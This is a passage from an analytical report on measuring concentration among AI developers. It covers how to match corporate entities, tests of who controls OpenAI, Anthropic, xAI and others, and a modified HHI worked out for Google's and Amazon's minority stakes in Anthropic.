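The ownership cut-off can determine which group a company is assigned to. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, in 2025, so Scale belongs to Meta's group under a 25% cut-off but is independent under a 50% one. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are each below 25%, so a search for parents in Orbis at either cut-off should leave Anthropic out of both companies' groups. Consolidated accounts depend on control, which a company can have without a majority of the shares.

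Unlike the others, beneficial-ownership registers are meant to reveal the people behind a company. They help when someone hides a holding behind a chain of shell companies, but are less useful for a start-up with a dozen venture investors, none of whom holds more than 25%. Access has also worsened. The EU's highest court ended the general public's right to search the registers in 2022, and the US Treasury exempted American companies from its reporting rule in March 2025.

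Exhibit 21, a company's list of its subsidiaries, is a good check on other sources because the company's lawyers prepare it under securities law. Gupta looked up 1,575 of the declared links in these lists and found 77.7% of them. The figure was 64.2% for links where the parent's and subsidiary's names share no word, compared with 0.16% when Gupta checked subsidiaries against the wrong parent's list. The links that weren't found may still be correct, since companies can leave out minor subsidiaries and the software could not read every list.

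Companies' own declarations need checking too. In the federal data, 86.3% of the entities that named a parent named themselves. This is correct for a company that nobody owns, but it creates many false links if an analyst doesn't remove these entries. Gupta also found 248 entities whose parent appeared in two versions of the same registry, and the parents' names agreed in only 73.8% of cases. Some disagreements came from recent changes of ownership, and others were mistakes, such as an entry that named an Australian subsidiary as the parent of Raytheon.

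Research trackers usually make these choices for their users. ETO, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), listed "Alphabet (including Google)" as one of 691 companies in its *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*. A separate field named subsidiaries whose patents, publications or staff counted towards the parent. ETO's *Documentation* explains that this field includes only subsidiaries that the underlying sources report separately, and that the list may be incomplete. If a subsidiary is missing, a user cannot tell whether ETO overlooked it or the source had already included it under the parent. The tracker was last updated in December 2024, before SpaceX bought xAI, and closed in May 2026.

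### A map of AI companies built from news

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, the network of AI companies and suppliers mentioned earlier, shows how much these decisions can change a dataset. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford started with 36 developers and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, investments and acquisitions, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. The searches returned more than 13,000 documents. An OpenAI model read each document twice and extracted pairs of organisations with the relationship between them.

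After removing people, unclear relationships and links unrelated to AI, the researchers had 15,406 different names.

| Step | Names remaining | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names as extracted | 15,406 | |
| Fuzzy matching of spelling variants | 12,907 | 2,499 |
| Merging company families and correcting bad matches | 9,699 | 3,208 |
| Dropping names with fewer than three mentions | 4,520 | 5,179 |

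Nearly half of the 70% reduction in names came from the last step, which removed rarely mentioned organisations without matching them to anything, so the reduction does not show that 70% of the names were duplicates. Among the merges, judgement about which companies belonged to the same family removed more names than fuzzy matching did.

In that step the researchers grouped DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini under Google. They acknowledge that some users would rather keep Google DeepMind separate from Google Cloud, and they published the original names so that others can group them differently. Someone studying who builds models might need to separate the two, while someone studying Google's bargaining power would probably combine them.

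The grouping was not entirely consistent. X and xAI remained separate in the final network, even though the dataset records that xAI bought X. The starting list also included both DeepMind and Google AI, so Google got two sets of searches, and the researchers later credited the results to one company. This may explain some of Google's lead as the most connected organisation in the network.

To check the extraction, the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources. They confirmed the article title, both names, the type of relationship and its status in 45 cases. They could not check four sources, and one relationship had the wrong status, "proposed" instead of "established". One error in the 46 they could check is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be as high as about 12%. The check also did not cover two important kinds of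 error, incorrect company families and relationships the search had missed.

Checking rows one at a time also doesn't show whether similar deals got similar labels. Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection and Google's deal with Character.AI were both licence-and-hire deals, but the dataset labels the first "ownership" and the second "employment". An analyst who merged every pair with an ownership label would combine Microsoft with Inflection but keep Google and Character.AI separate.

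The concentration scores are low. On a scale from 0 to 1, the HHI is 0.036 for relationships involving models, equivalent to about 28 organisations with equal shares, and 0.054 for computing and hardware, equivalent to about 18. The scores are based on shares of relationships, which differ from market shares in more ways than deal size.

The researchers counted each type of relationship between two organisations once for every month in which it appeared. Microsoft and OpenAI appeared together in all 48 months, and their investment, supply and partnership links could add up to 134 relationships. A larger contract that the press covered once would add one. A bank that buys from ten model developers also gains share of the network in the same way as a developer that sells to ten banks. The scores are a reasonable guide to which organisations have many publicly reported ties, but they should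 not be compared with the US threshold of 1,800.

### Checking ownership data against independent lists

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) offers a better model for checking ownership. It used Wikipedia and Wikidata to find the owners of 9,761 news sites and calculated an HHI of web traffic for each of 77 countries. Grouping sites by owner multiplied a country's HHI by a median of 1.30.

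The study then compared the site owners it had identified with a directory of US newspapers that Northwestern University's Medill school had compiled separately. The two sources had 638 sites in common.

| What counts as agreement | Share of sites | Share of traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same current owner | 73.5% | 91.9% |
| Same current or previous owner | 93.6% | 98.8% |

About three-quarters of the disagreements (second row) came from a single recent sale that Wikipedia's editors had not yet recorded. Carragher checked the conflicting cases and found that the Medill directory was usually right. Wikipedia's entries for AI companies are likely to lag in the same way, though volunteers probably update xAI's entry faster than a local newspaper's.

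Agreement was much higher when weighted by traffic than when counted by site, because most of the errors were on small sites. The traffic figure is more useful for an HHI, since a dataset could be right about 99% of companies and still produce a bad score if it got the market leader wrong.

Carragher also compared the dataset with a British directory and found that it included 54% of the directory's corporate-owned outlets but only 9% of its independent ones. A similar list of AI developers might include every lab owned by a large technology company but miss university groups and small start-ups.

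Outdated ownership records and missing owners push the HHI in opposite directions, so the scores are not reliable lower bounds, especially in countries where few sites have a known owner. Most acquisitions combine companies, so old records usually understate concentration, and Carragher suggests treating the scores as lower bounds for that reason. But the study also left out the 30% of traffic that went to sites with no known owner, which inflates every known owner's share. Countries with worse coverage did tend to have higher scores.

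The study also repeated its calculations under different ownership rules, such as crediting a jointly owned site to its first owner instead of dividing it among all of them. The ranking of countries hardly changed. Including non-news websites had a bigger effect. It roughly quadrupled the US score, because the large platforms have so much traffic.

### Auditing the matches

An audit should start with the largest companies, because the HHI squares each company's share. If a company with a share of s% is recorded as two equal halves, the HHI falls by s²/2 points. The drop is 392 points for a company with 28%, like OpenAI in Epoch's users series, and 2 points for a company with 2%.

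Failing to link a small subsidiary to a large parent can matter. The missed link lowers the score by twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares, so if the parent has 28%, missing a subsidiary with about 1.8% causes an error of 100 points. An analyst could therefore check every name above 1.8% individually.

Below that level, no single missed subsidiary of the largest company can move the score by 100 points, but several together can. The analyst can calculate the worst case by assuming that all the unchecked names belong to the largest company. If they hold 5% of the market in total, the true score is at most 305 points higher than the reported one (2 × 28 × 5, plus 5²).

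An analyst can find false splits by collecting each large company's former names, product names and subsidiaries from Exhibit 21, the LEI records and recent news, then searching the rest of the list for them. For xAI, that means searching for X.AI, SpaceXAI, SpaceX, X and Grok. The analyst can find false merges by reading every original name that the software placed under each large company. Short and common names need the most attention.

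Gupta tried to find false merges automatically by flagging families whose members' names look unrelated. The rule caught real errors, including a removals company listed as the parent of 103 waste-management businesses, but it also flagged Arctic Slope Regional Corporation, an Alaskan conglomerate whose subsidiaries really do have unrelated names. Gupta then reviewed 28 large families by hand, rejected 8 and published the reasons for all 28 decisions, including the accepted ones, so readers can check whether only inconvenient families were removed. Gupta also repeated the tests without the exclusions, and the matchers did even worse.

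For the many small companies, checking a random sample of links is enough. If 300 randomly chosen links contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But the sample is drawn from links the analyst accepted, so it can reveal only false merges. To estimate how many links are missing, the analyst has to take a list someone else compiled, such as the subsidiaries in Exhibit 21, and count how many the matching found.

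## Deciding who controls a developer

After identifying the legal entities, the analyst needs a test of control to decide which of them belong under one ultimate parent. Control is the power to decide what a company does. It usually comes with a large economic interest, meaning a right to a share of the company's profits or value, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated the two.

### Votes, board seats and accounts

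The simplest test of control is whether one holder has more than half of the votes. Shares in the same company can carry ten votes, one vote or none, so the analyst multiplies each holder's shares by the votes per share, adds any votes the holder can cast for others by proxy, and divides by the total votes. For example, if a founder has 100 shares with ten votes each and the public has 900 shares with one vote each, the founder owns 10% of the stock but casts 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53%.

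Shareholders vote rarely, while directors hire the chief executive and approve budgets and large deals. One test of control is therefore who can appoint and remove more than half of the directors. This usually gives the same result as a test based on shareholder votes, because whoever has most of the votes normally elects the board. The results differ when a company's charter gives the right to appoint directors to a special class of shares. Appointment and removal need separate checks, because a holder who can remove directors but not choose their successors can obstruct a board without running it.

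The accounting test asks which company consolidates the developer, that is, includes all of its revenue, costs, assets and debts in its own accounts. US rules first ask whether the developer is a variable interest entity. Roughly, this is a company whose shareholders do not really run it or bear its risks, for example because they have put in too little money to pay for its activities. Votes do not settle who controls such an entity. Its parent is the company that meets two conditions:

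- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results.
- It stands to bear losses or receive gains that could be significant to the entity.

If the developer is not a variable interest entity, the shareholder with most of the votes normally consolidates it, unless other shareholders can block ordinary business decisions.

An investor with significant influence over a company but not control uses the equity method. It reports its share of the company's profit or loss, but none of the company's revenue. US rules generally presume significant influence when an investor holds at least 20% of the votes.

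A holder can control a company through votes and board seats without any economic interest in it, but the parent of a variable interest entity must have both power over it and money at stake. Control can also depend on which accounting rules the investor follows. Under international rules, a company with 48% of the votes may have control if the rest are spread among thousands of small holders who do not act together. US rules would usually not let that company consolidate on votes alone. A list based only on consolidated accounts could therefore treat two identical stakes differently.

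### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind is the easy case because Alphabet passes every test of control. The lab combines DeepMind, a British company that Google bought, with Google Brain, which was never a separate company. A search of company registers would therefore find only part of the lab, but both parts belong to Alphabet.

xAI became an equally plain case in February 2026. Nevada records show that the deal closed on 2 February and made Space Exploration Technologies Corp., SpaceX's legal name, the managing member of X.AI Holdings, according to B2B News' *SpaceX absorbs xAI before IPO* (2026). A managing member runs a limited liability company, much as a board runs a corporation. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people who spoke to the reporters of Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

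A month earlier, Tesla, which Elon Musk also runs, had disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI's preferred stock (Fortune, 2026). That is less than 1% of the $250 billion, so the stake alone is far too small to give Tesla control.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI turned an independent developer into a division, but it should not have changed the HHI for frontier models, because SpaceX had no models of its own to add to xAI's share. The deal matters more for data collection, because xAI's finances are now part of a rocket and satellite company's accounts. An analyst using SpaceX's total revenue would badly overstate its share of AI.

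Musk ran both companies before the deal, so a list that traces control to people might have grouped them earlier. It would also put Meta under Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of Meta's votes. Counting developers is simpler if the list stops at the highest organisation. A separate column for any controlling person is still useful, because one person can direct several companies that have no common parent.

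### OpenAI

OpenAI completed a reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The non-profit at the top is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business below it is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the business, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees held 47%.

No shareholder in that list has a majority, and Microsoft's stake is slightly larger than the Foundation's. But the Foundation alone has special rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace directors at any time, so it passes the board test with about a quarter of the stock. A non-profit has no owners, so the chain of ownership ends with the Foundation, which is the ultimate parent.

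The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that scrutinised the restructuring, says the Foundation has the sole right to appoint directors but a non-exclusive right to dismiss them. Other parties with a removal right could disrupt the board by dismissing directors, but the Foundation would still name the replacements. The Foundation also has approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to stop the release of a model.

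A harder objection is that nearly the same people run the Foundation and the company. When the structure took effect, the Foundation's board had eight members, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Seven were also to sit on the company's board and the eighth was to be a non-voting observer, with a second director due to become an observer within a year. This overlap raises a fair question about how independently the Foundation would supervise the company, but it does not make anyone else the controller.

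Microsoft's accounts support leaving OpenAI out of its group. Microsoft uses the equity method for its OpenAI investment, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. Losses at OpenAI cut Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Dividing that by a 27% stake gives about the $11.5 billion in the headline. Microsoft's stake was larger before the reorganisation, so OpenAI's actual loss may have been smaller.

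Game Industry Library (2026), summarising Microsoft's report for the following quarter, puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27% "on an as-converted basis", which counts securities that can become shares as though they already had. Microsoft had committed $13 billion and paid in $11.7 billion by the end of 2025. A post on Bubbles gives the same percentage for March 2026, with $11.8 billion paid in. It also attributes most of Microsoft's $5.9 billion of net gains on OpenAI over nine months to a dilution gain, meaning that Microsoft's percentage fell but its remaining stake was worth more.

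These percentages will keep changing as OpenAI issues shares. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's stock at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to more shares at $26.8 billion. None of this changes who appoints the board, so an analyst can update the economic interests without reassessing who controls OpenAI.

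OpenAI is also an important Microsoft customer. Microsoft reported that no customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the nine months to March 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI then supplied $10 billion, or about 11%, in the quarter to September. This dependence gives each company leverage over the other, but it does not let Microsoft choose OpenAI's directors.

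### Anthropic

The tests give different results for Anthropic. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, which divide power and money as follows.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
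| F | The co-founders' company (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The votes test points to the co-founders' company as Anthropic's controller. Nasdaq's rules lead to a similar answer, since they class Anthropic as a "controlled company". But the Class F share does not elect the trust's directors, so the board test points to the trust.

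Under accounting rules, the company probably has no parent. Neither special share has economic rights, so neither holder seems to have the financial exposure that the rules on variable interest entities require. Amazon and Google have large economic interests but no ordinary votes. If either sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares will generally become Class A shares, which carry votes, but all the Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.

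The founders' power is conditional. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. Lichtenberg also reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic. The seven founders therefore own roughly 10% of the company between them, although they can outvote everyone else.

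In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, because they can overrule the trust in a serious dispute if the employees side with them. Once enough founders have left, Mowshowitz expects the trust to take over. That seems reasonable, but founders who need the employees' support to overrule the trust have less control over Anthropic than Alphabet has over DeepMind.

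A count of developers doesn't have to settle whether the founders' company or the trust has the final say over Anthropic. Neither controls another frontier developer, so Anthropic is one independent developer either way. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes would be the first that Anthropic's leaders had ever had. A record for 2025 should therefore show the trust's rights but no founder majority from a Class F share.

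### Alibaba's stakes and contracts

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models and also invests in rival developers. Its annual report for the year to March 2024 disclosed a stake of about 36% in Moonshot AI, bought for roughly $800 million. Alibaba was also a large minority shareholder in MiniMax when that company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's share structure at the listing gave its founder extra votes.

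A 36% stake puts Moonshot in Alibaba's group under a 25% ownership cut-off, but not under a majority test. Alibaba's stake has probably shrunk since 2024, because Moonshot has raised money from other investors. Investors with stakes that large also tend to negotiate board seats and vetoes, but Moonshot is private and its shareholder agreements are not public. The disclosed stake therefore doesn't prove that Alibaba controls Moonshot, and outsiders can't tell who does.

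Alibaba's own group shows how a company can control another without owning any of it. China restricts foreign ownership of some internet businesses, and Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company. Chinese citizens, directly or through partnerships, therefore own the companies that hold the restricted licences. Alibaba's annual reports describe the contracts that tie those companies to the group:

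1. Alibaba lends the registered owners the money for their shares.
2. The owners give Alibaba an option to buy the shares and pledge them as security.
3. They also sign over their voting rights.
4. A service agreement passes the licensed company's profits to Alibaba.

Alibaba controls some Chinese companies through contracts and consolidates them as variable interest entities, though their share registers would not list it as an owner. An analyst who relied on the registers would count one group as several. The contracts are less secure than shares, and Alibaba warns investors that Chinese courts or regulators might not uphold them, so the record should give "contract" as the basis of control.

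### Data centres with outside owners

AI companies also create separate companies to own data centres or chips. In a joint venture, two or more companies share ownership. A special-purpose company exists for one project and usually borrows against it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors or data-centre builders partly own some of xAI's sites through such arrangements, and will partly own Hyperion, a site Meta is building.

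Under terms Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the Hyperion data centre venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta manages the construction and rents the site, initially for four years with options to extend. Meta guarantees the investors part of the site's value if it leaves within the first 16 years. The venture pays for buildings, power and cooling, so the chips may well stay on Meta's books.

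Blue Owl's funds own most of the venture, and Meta does not consolidate it. Whether Meta should consolidate it depends on which activities most affect the venture's results. Meta looks like the controller if those activities are building and running the site, but the outside investors have a better claim if the most important activity is finding a new tenant or a buyer after Meta leaves. In either case, Meta uses the data centre during the lease.

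Leases can make that use look small. A tenant normally puts a lease on its balance sheet once it starts, but only for the period it is reasonably certain to stay. If that period is four years, the debt recorded is small compared with the cost of a site that will last for decades. Developers can finance chips in a similar way. In *Anthropic's S-1*, the share broker Augment describes a reported off-balance-sheet lease of about $36 billion in chips for Anthropic. Augment compiled that account before Anthropic's filing was public, so the amount still needs to be checked against the filing.

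Listing these companies as independent owners would make computing look less concentrated than it is. Epoch avoids most of this problem by crediting jointly owned sites to the technology company, and it says that it attributes ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. That approach suits a study of who can use chips, but not a lender who needs to know who owns them. An analyst can serve both purposes by recording the legal owner, the controller and the user in separate columns.

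### A decision order

The following order gives the board more weight than the general votes, because directors make most of the decisions that matter to a developer.

1. Choose a date, and list the votes, appointment rights, contracts and economic interests in force on it.
2. Look for one organisation that can appoint and remove a majority of the board. Record it as the controller unless a different organisation has a majority of the general votes.
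3. If nobody has a special right over the board, look for a majority of the votes, including votes held by proxy.
4. If that fails too, look for control by contract, starting with any company that consolidates the developer.
5. Repeat the exercise for the controller, and stop at an organisation that no other organisation controls.

| Developer | Majority of general votes | Appoints board majority | Consolidates the developer | Entry |
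| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet | Alphabet | Alphabet |
| xAI, since February 2026 | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| OpenAI | No holder known | OpenAI Foundation | Not Microsoft | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Co-founders' company | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Probably nobody | No single controller |
| Moonshot AI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Unknown |

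An analyst should record "no single controller" only after reading the governing documents and finding either that nobody passes any test of control or that different organisations pass different ones. The developer then counts as its own ultimate parent. The entry should list each organisation with partial control, its power, the document that grants that power and any event that would end it, such as the departure of a fifth Anthropic founder. If the same organisation has partial control of two developers, the analyst should keep them separate but flag the pair, since one more board seat or contract could justify counting them as one.

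The analyst enters "unknown" when the documents are missing. The analyst also treats that developer as separate for now, but should check again when the developer publishes a prospectus.

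## Weighting minority investments

Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and has no votes there. It gains when Anthropic does well, but it doesn't set Claude's prices or keep all of Anthropic's profit. Counting the two either as one company or as unrelated companies would therefore misstate their relationship.

Suppose a customer is worth $100 in profit to whichever developer serves them, and 40% of the customers who leave Google's Gemini switch to Claude. For each customer Google loses, Anthropic gains $40 on average, and Google gets back 13.4% of that, or $5.36. Losing customers therefore hurts Google slightly less, so it has slightly less reason to keep Gemini cheap. Anthropic's incentives stay the same, because it has no stake in Google and gets nothing back when a customer leaves Claude for Gemini.

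The modified HHI puts such incentives on the same scale as the ordinary HHI. Bresnahan and Salop introduced it in 1986 for joint ventures between competitors. Salop and O'Brien's *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000) developed it into a general framework for partial stakes that treats an investor's economic interest and its control as separate quantities.

### Deriving the modified HHI

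The derivation assumes that a firm's manager tries to serve its owners, some of whom also own parts of its competitors. It uses these symbols:

- πₖ is the profit of firm k.
- βᵢₖ is owner i's economic interest in firm k, as a fraction of that firm's profit.
- γᵢⱼ is owner i's control weight in firm j, meaning how much firm j's manager cares about owner i's returns.
- sⱼ is firm j's market share.

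Owner i earns Σₖ βᵢₖπₖ from all its holdings together. The manager of firm j adds up these returns across the owners, giving each owner its control weight, and tries to make the total as large as possible:

Σᵢ γᵢⱼ (Σₖ βᵢₖπₖ)

Dividing this by the total weight on firm j's own profit does not change the manager's best decision, and it makes the expression easier to read:

πⱼ + Σₖ≠ⱼ wⱼₖπₖ, where wⱼₖ = Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ / Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ

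The weight wⱼₖ is the amount of its own profit that firm j would give up for firm k to earn one more dollar. It is zero for unrelated firms and one for firms that have merged.

The next step needs a model of competition. In the Cournot model, firms sell identical products and each chooses how much to produce. Let P be the price, cⱼ firm j's cost of making one more unit and xⱼ its output. Selling one more unit earns P − cⱼ but lowers the market price by a small amount δ on every unit that anyone sells. An ordinary manager counts that loss only on the firm's own units. A manager whose owners hold stakes in competitors also counts part of the loss on the competitors' units, so the best output satisfies

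P − cⱼ = δ(xⱼ + Σₖ≠ⱼ wⱼₖxₖ)

Dividing both sides by P turns the left side into the firm's profit margin and the outputs into market shares:

(P − cⱼ)/P = (sⱼ + Σₖ≠ⱼ wⱼₖsₖ)/η

Here η is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Averaging the margins across all firms, in proportion to their shares, gives a sum divided by η. That sum, with shares in percent, is the modified HHI:

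Modified HHI = HHI + Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ wⱼₖsⱼsₖ

If no firm's manager cares about a competitor's profit, every w is zero and only the ordinary HHI remains.

The connection to profit margins depends on the Cournot model, which fits AI only loosely because developers' products differ and developers mostly set prices, not quantities. The calculations below also use shares of computing capacity because reliable revenue shares are missing. The results show how strong a link between companies is compared with a merger, but do not predict prices.

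### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google's shareholders own all of Google and, through it, a fraction β of Anthropic. Epoch AI's median estimates put Google DeepMind's share of the five leading US developers' compute at 25.8% at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's at 19.4%. The product of the two unrounded shares is 501.8. The increase in the index then depends on who controls Anthropic.

| Situation | Weight Google puts on Anthropic's profit | Weight Anthropic puts on Google's profit | Increase | Result with β = 0.134 |
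| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive stake | β | 0 | β × product | 67 |
| Full merger | 1 | 1 | 2 × product | 1,004 |
| Full control through the partial stake | β | 1/β | (β + 1/β) × product | 3,812 |

Without any links, the HHI for the five developers is about 2,220. It rises to about 2,290 with a passive stake, 3,220 with a merger and 6,030 with full control through the partial stake.

Owning 13.4% of a company could be worse for competition than owning all of it. Suppose a customer would bring Anthropic $100 in profit as a Claude user but would bring Google only $20 as a Gemini user. A merged company would keep that customer on Claude. If Google controlled Anthropic but owned only 13.4% of it, Google would get $13.40 from the customer as a Claude user and $20 as a Gemini user. Google would therefore want Anthropic to turn the customer away, and Anthropic's other shareholders would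 bear most of the loss.

Google would sacrifice up to $7.46 of Anthropic's profit to earn one more dollar itself, because its share of Anthropic's profit (β) is 0.134, and 1/0.134 is 7.46. The conflict between the two companies' interests shrinks as β rises. When β is 100%, the full-control formula gives the same result as a merger.

The increase of 3,812 is an extreme case even for an investor with control, because Delaware law lets minority shareholders sue a controlling shareholder that enriches itself at the company's expense. If the threat of a lawsuit fully deterred this, Anthropic would pursue its own profit, and the increase would fall back to 67.

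The passive case best describes Google's current position, since the co-founders' company and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold the power at Anthropic. But an investor can have influence without votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public documents. These targets probably encourage Anthropic to compete harder, but if it needs the money, it may still hesitate to anger Google.

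A small amount of influence would matter more than a fairly large change in the stake. If Anthropic's managers valued a dollar of Google's profit as much as seven cents of Anthropic's, the increase would rise from 67 to 102 points. Google would need to own almost 20% of Anthropic for a purely passive stake to produce an increase of 100 points.

The passive result also depends on the compute estimates, ranging from 52 to 81 points as DeepMind's compute moves across Epoch's 90% interval with the other four at their medians. The denominator has a larger effect. If the market includes all 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running worldwide, the passive stake adds only 10 points and a full merger adds 147.

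Google may have a similar, smaller link to SpaceXAI. It invested in SpaceX in 2015 and, if it kept its shares, gained an interest in a third developer when SpaceX bought xAI. Each 1% of SpaceX that Google holds would add about 2.6 points.

The modified HHI also takes market shares as given, so it accounts for the softer competition that a stake may cause but not for how the investment may have strengthened a competitor. Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion before the listing, according to Lichtenberg. Without that money Anthropic might have been a much weaker competitor.

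### The size and terms of the stakes

When Anthropic listed, seven of its suppliers bought $26 billion of its non-voting stock at the offering price of $83. In *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) used the final prospectus to calculate what each supplier received. In the table, the figures for Amazon and Google cover their whole holdings, while the other figures cover only shares bought in this sale.

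| Investor | Shares | Percentage of Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon (not part of the sale) | 1,936 million | 14.6% |
| Google | 1,775 million | 13.4% |
| Nvidia | 120 million | 0.91% |
| AMD | 30 million | 0.23% |
| Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft | 12 million each | 0.09% each |
| TSMC Partners | 6 million | 0.05% |

Some of these purchases were part of larger deals. AMD's, for example, partly fulfilled a commitment to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock, which it had made in a hardware supply agreement. Google's agreement capped the stake it could hold. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), if the full purchase had taken Google over the cap, it would have received fewer shares and a note for the remaining money.

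The percentages depend on which shares one counts. Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing, and Google's 1.77 billion are 13.4% of them. Accountants exclude 847 million of the outstanding shares because they belong to a fund that Anthropic itself owns, which raises Google's stake to 14.3%. Adding every share that Anthropic may issue under its stock plans, notes and other commitments brings the total to 18.1 billion and lowers Google's stake to 9.8%. The passive increase under these three counts is 67, 72 and 49 points, respectively.

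Amazon's stake is harder to state because of its convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for stock. The notes' $6.2 billion principal converts into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. The conversion price is about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The 1.84 billion shares were worth $152.8 billion at the offering price.

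Anthropic issued only 293 million of the 1.84 billion shares at the listing, because a contract stops the notes from converting once Amazon's stake reaches 12%. The remaining notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic repays any left at maturity in cash. Full conversion would raise Amazon's stake from 14.6% to 23.6%.

Amazon's stake can be 14.6% despite a 12% cap, presumably because the contract measures the cap against a wider share count than the outstanding total, which makes Amazon's percentage smaller. The shares from Amazon's preferred stock alone were about 12.4% of the outstanding total, already above the cap, yet some notes still converted.

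I think 23.6% is the better estimate of Amazon's economic interest. The notes convert at a tiny fraction of the market price, so their value moves almost exactly with the share price. Amazon could also have waived the cap at the listing but chose not to. The main risk is that Amazon still holds unconverted notes at maturity and gets only cash. The correct figure for a record of legal ownership is 14.6%.

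Neither figure measures control. Under Anthropic's filing, its non-voting stock has the same economic rights as the public's shares, so for these holders β can be large while γ is close to zero.

### Why Amazon's stake barely changes the index

Amazon has a larger stake in Anthropic than Google does, but the stake adds almost nothing to an index of model developers because the formula multiplies it by both companies' market shares. Amazon sells its own Nova models, but Epoch doesn't count it among the five leading developers. If Amazon's market share is zero, the increase is 0.146 × 0 × 19.4, or zero. The increase is still zero if the stake is 23.6% or if Amazon is assumed to have full control.

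If Amazon had 1% of the market, the increase would be about 3 points with a 14.6% stake and 5 points with a 23.6% stake. An analyst who expects Nova to become an important competitor would need to repeat the calculation with a larger market share for Amazon.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic could still harm competition even if the result is zero, because the modified HHI measures only links between competitors, and Amazon mainly supplies Anthropic with computing and resells Claude. A link between a supplier and a customer can affect competition in other ways, some of them good for customers. If Amazon raises Anthropic's computing bill by $1, its 14.6% stake loses about 15 cents of value, which gives Amazon a small reason not to overcharge. But the stake also gives Amazon a reason to favour Anthropic over other developers when chips are scarce.

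Anthropic, by contrast, warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put other customers first, "including competitors in which they have invested", as Lichtenberg reports. Google both competes with Anthropic and supplies it, so the 67 points for its stake do not account for its role as a supplier.

### Investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic

Several large technology companies own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in March 2026 and bought 0.09% of Anthropic in November. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and committed up to $50 billion, part of it conditional, to the OpenAI funding round announced in February 2026. Nvidia owns at least 0.91% of Anthropic and committed $30 billion to the same round. At that round's valuation, Amazon's full commitment would buy about 6% of OpenAI and Nvidia's would buy about 3.6%.

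The OpenAI percentages are rough. Siegler (2026) warns in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that such estimates are imperfect because the companies have raised money so often and through so many kinds of deal, including computing in exchange for a share of profits. Siegler argues that the investors avoid controlling stakes only because control would attract regulators. That is plausible, but OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own reasons for keeping control.

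The modified HHI treats these investors differently from Google. Google competes with Anthropic and sets Gemini's prices, so its stake in Anthropic can change how Google behaves even if the stake gives it no influence over Anthropic. An investor that only holds shares in two competitors sets neither company's prices, so it can soften competition between them only if the managers of at least one of them take its interests into account.

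Formally, these investors have little power to make that happen. Amazon's Anthropic stock has no votes, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors. Shared investors whose control weights are zero in both companies add nothing to the index, however large their stakes.

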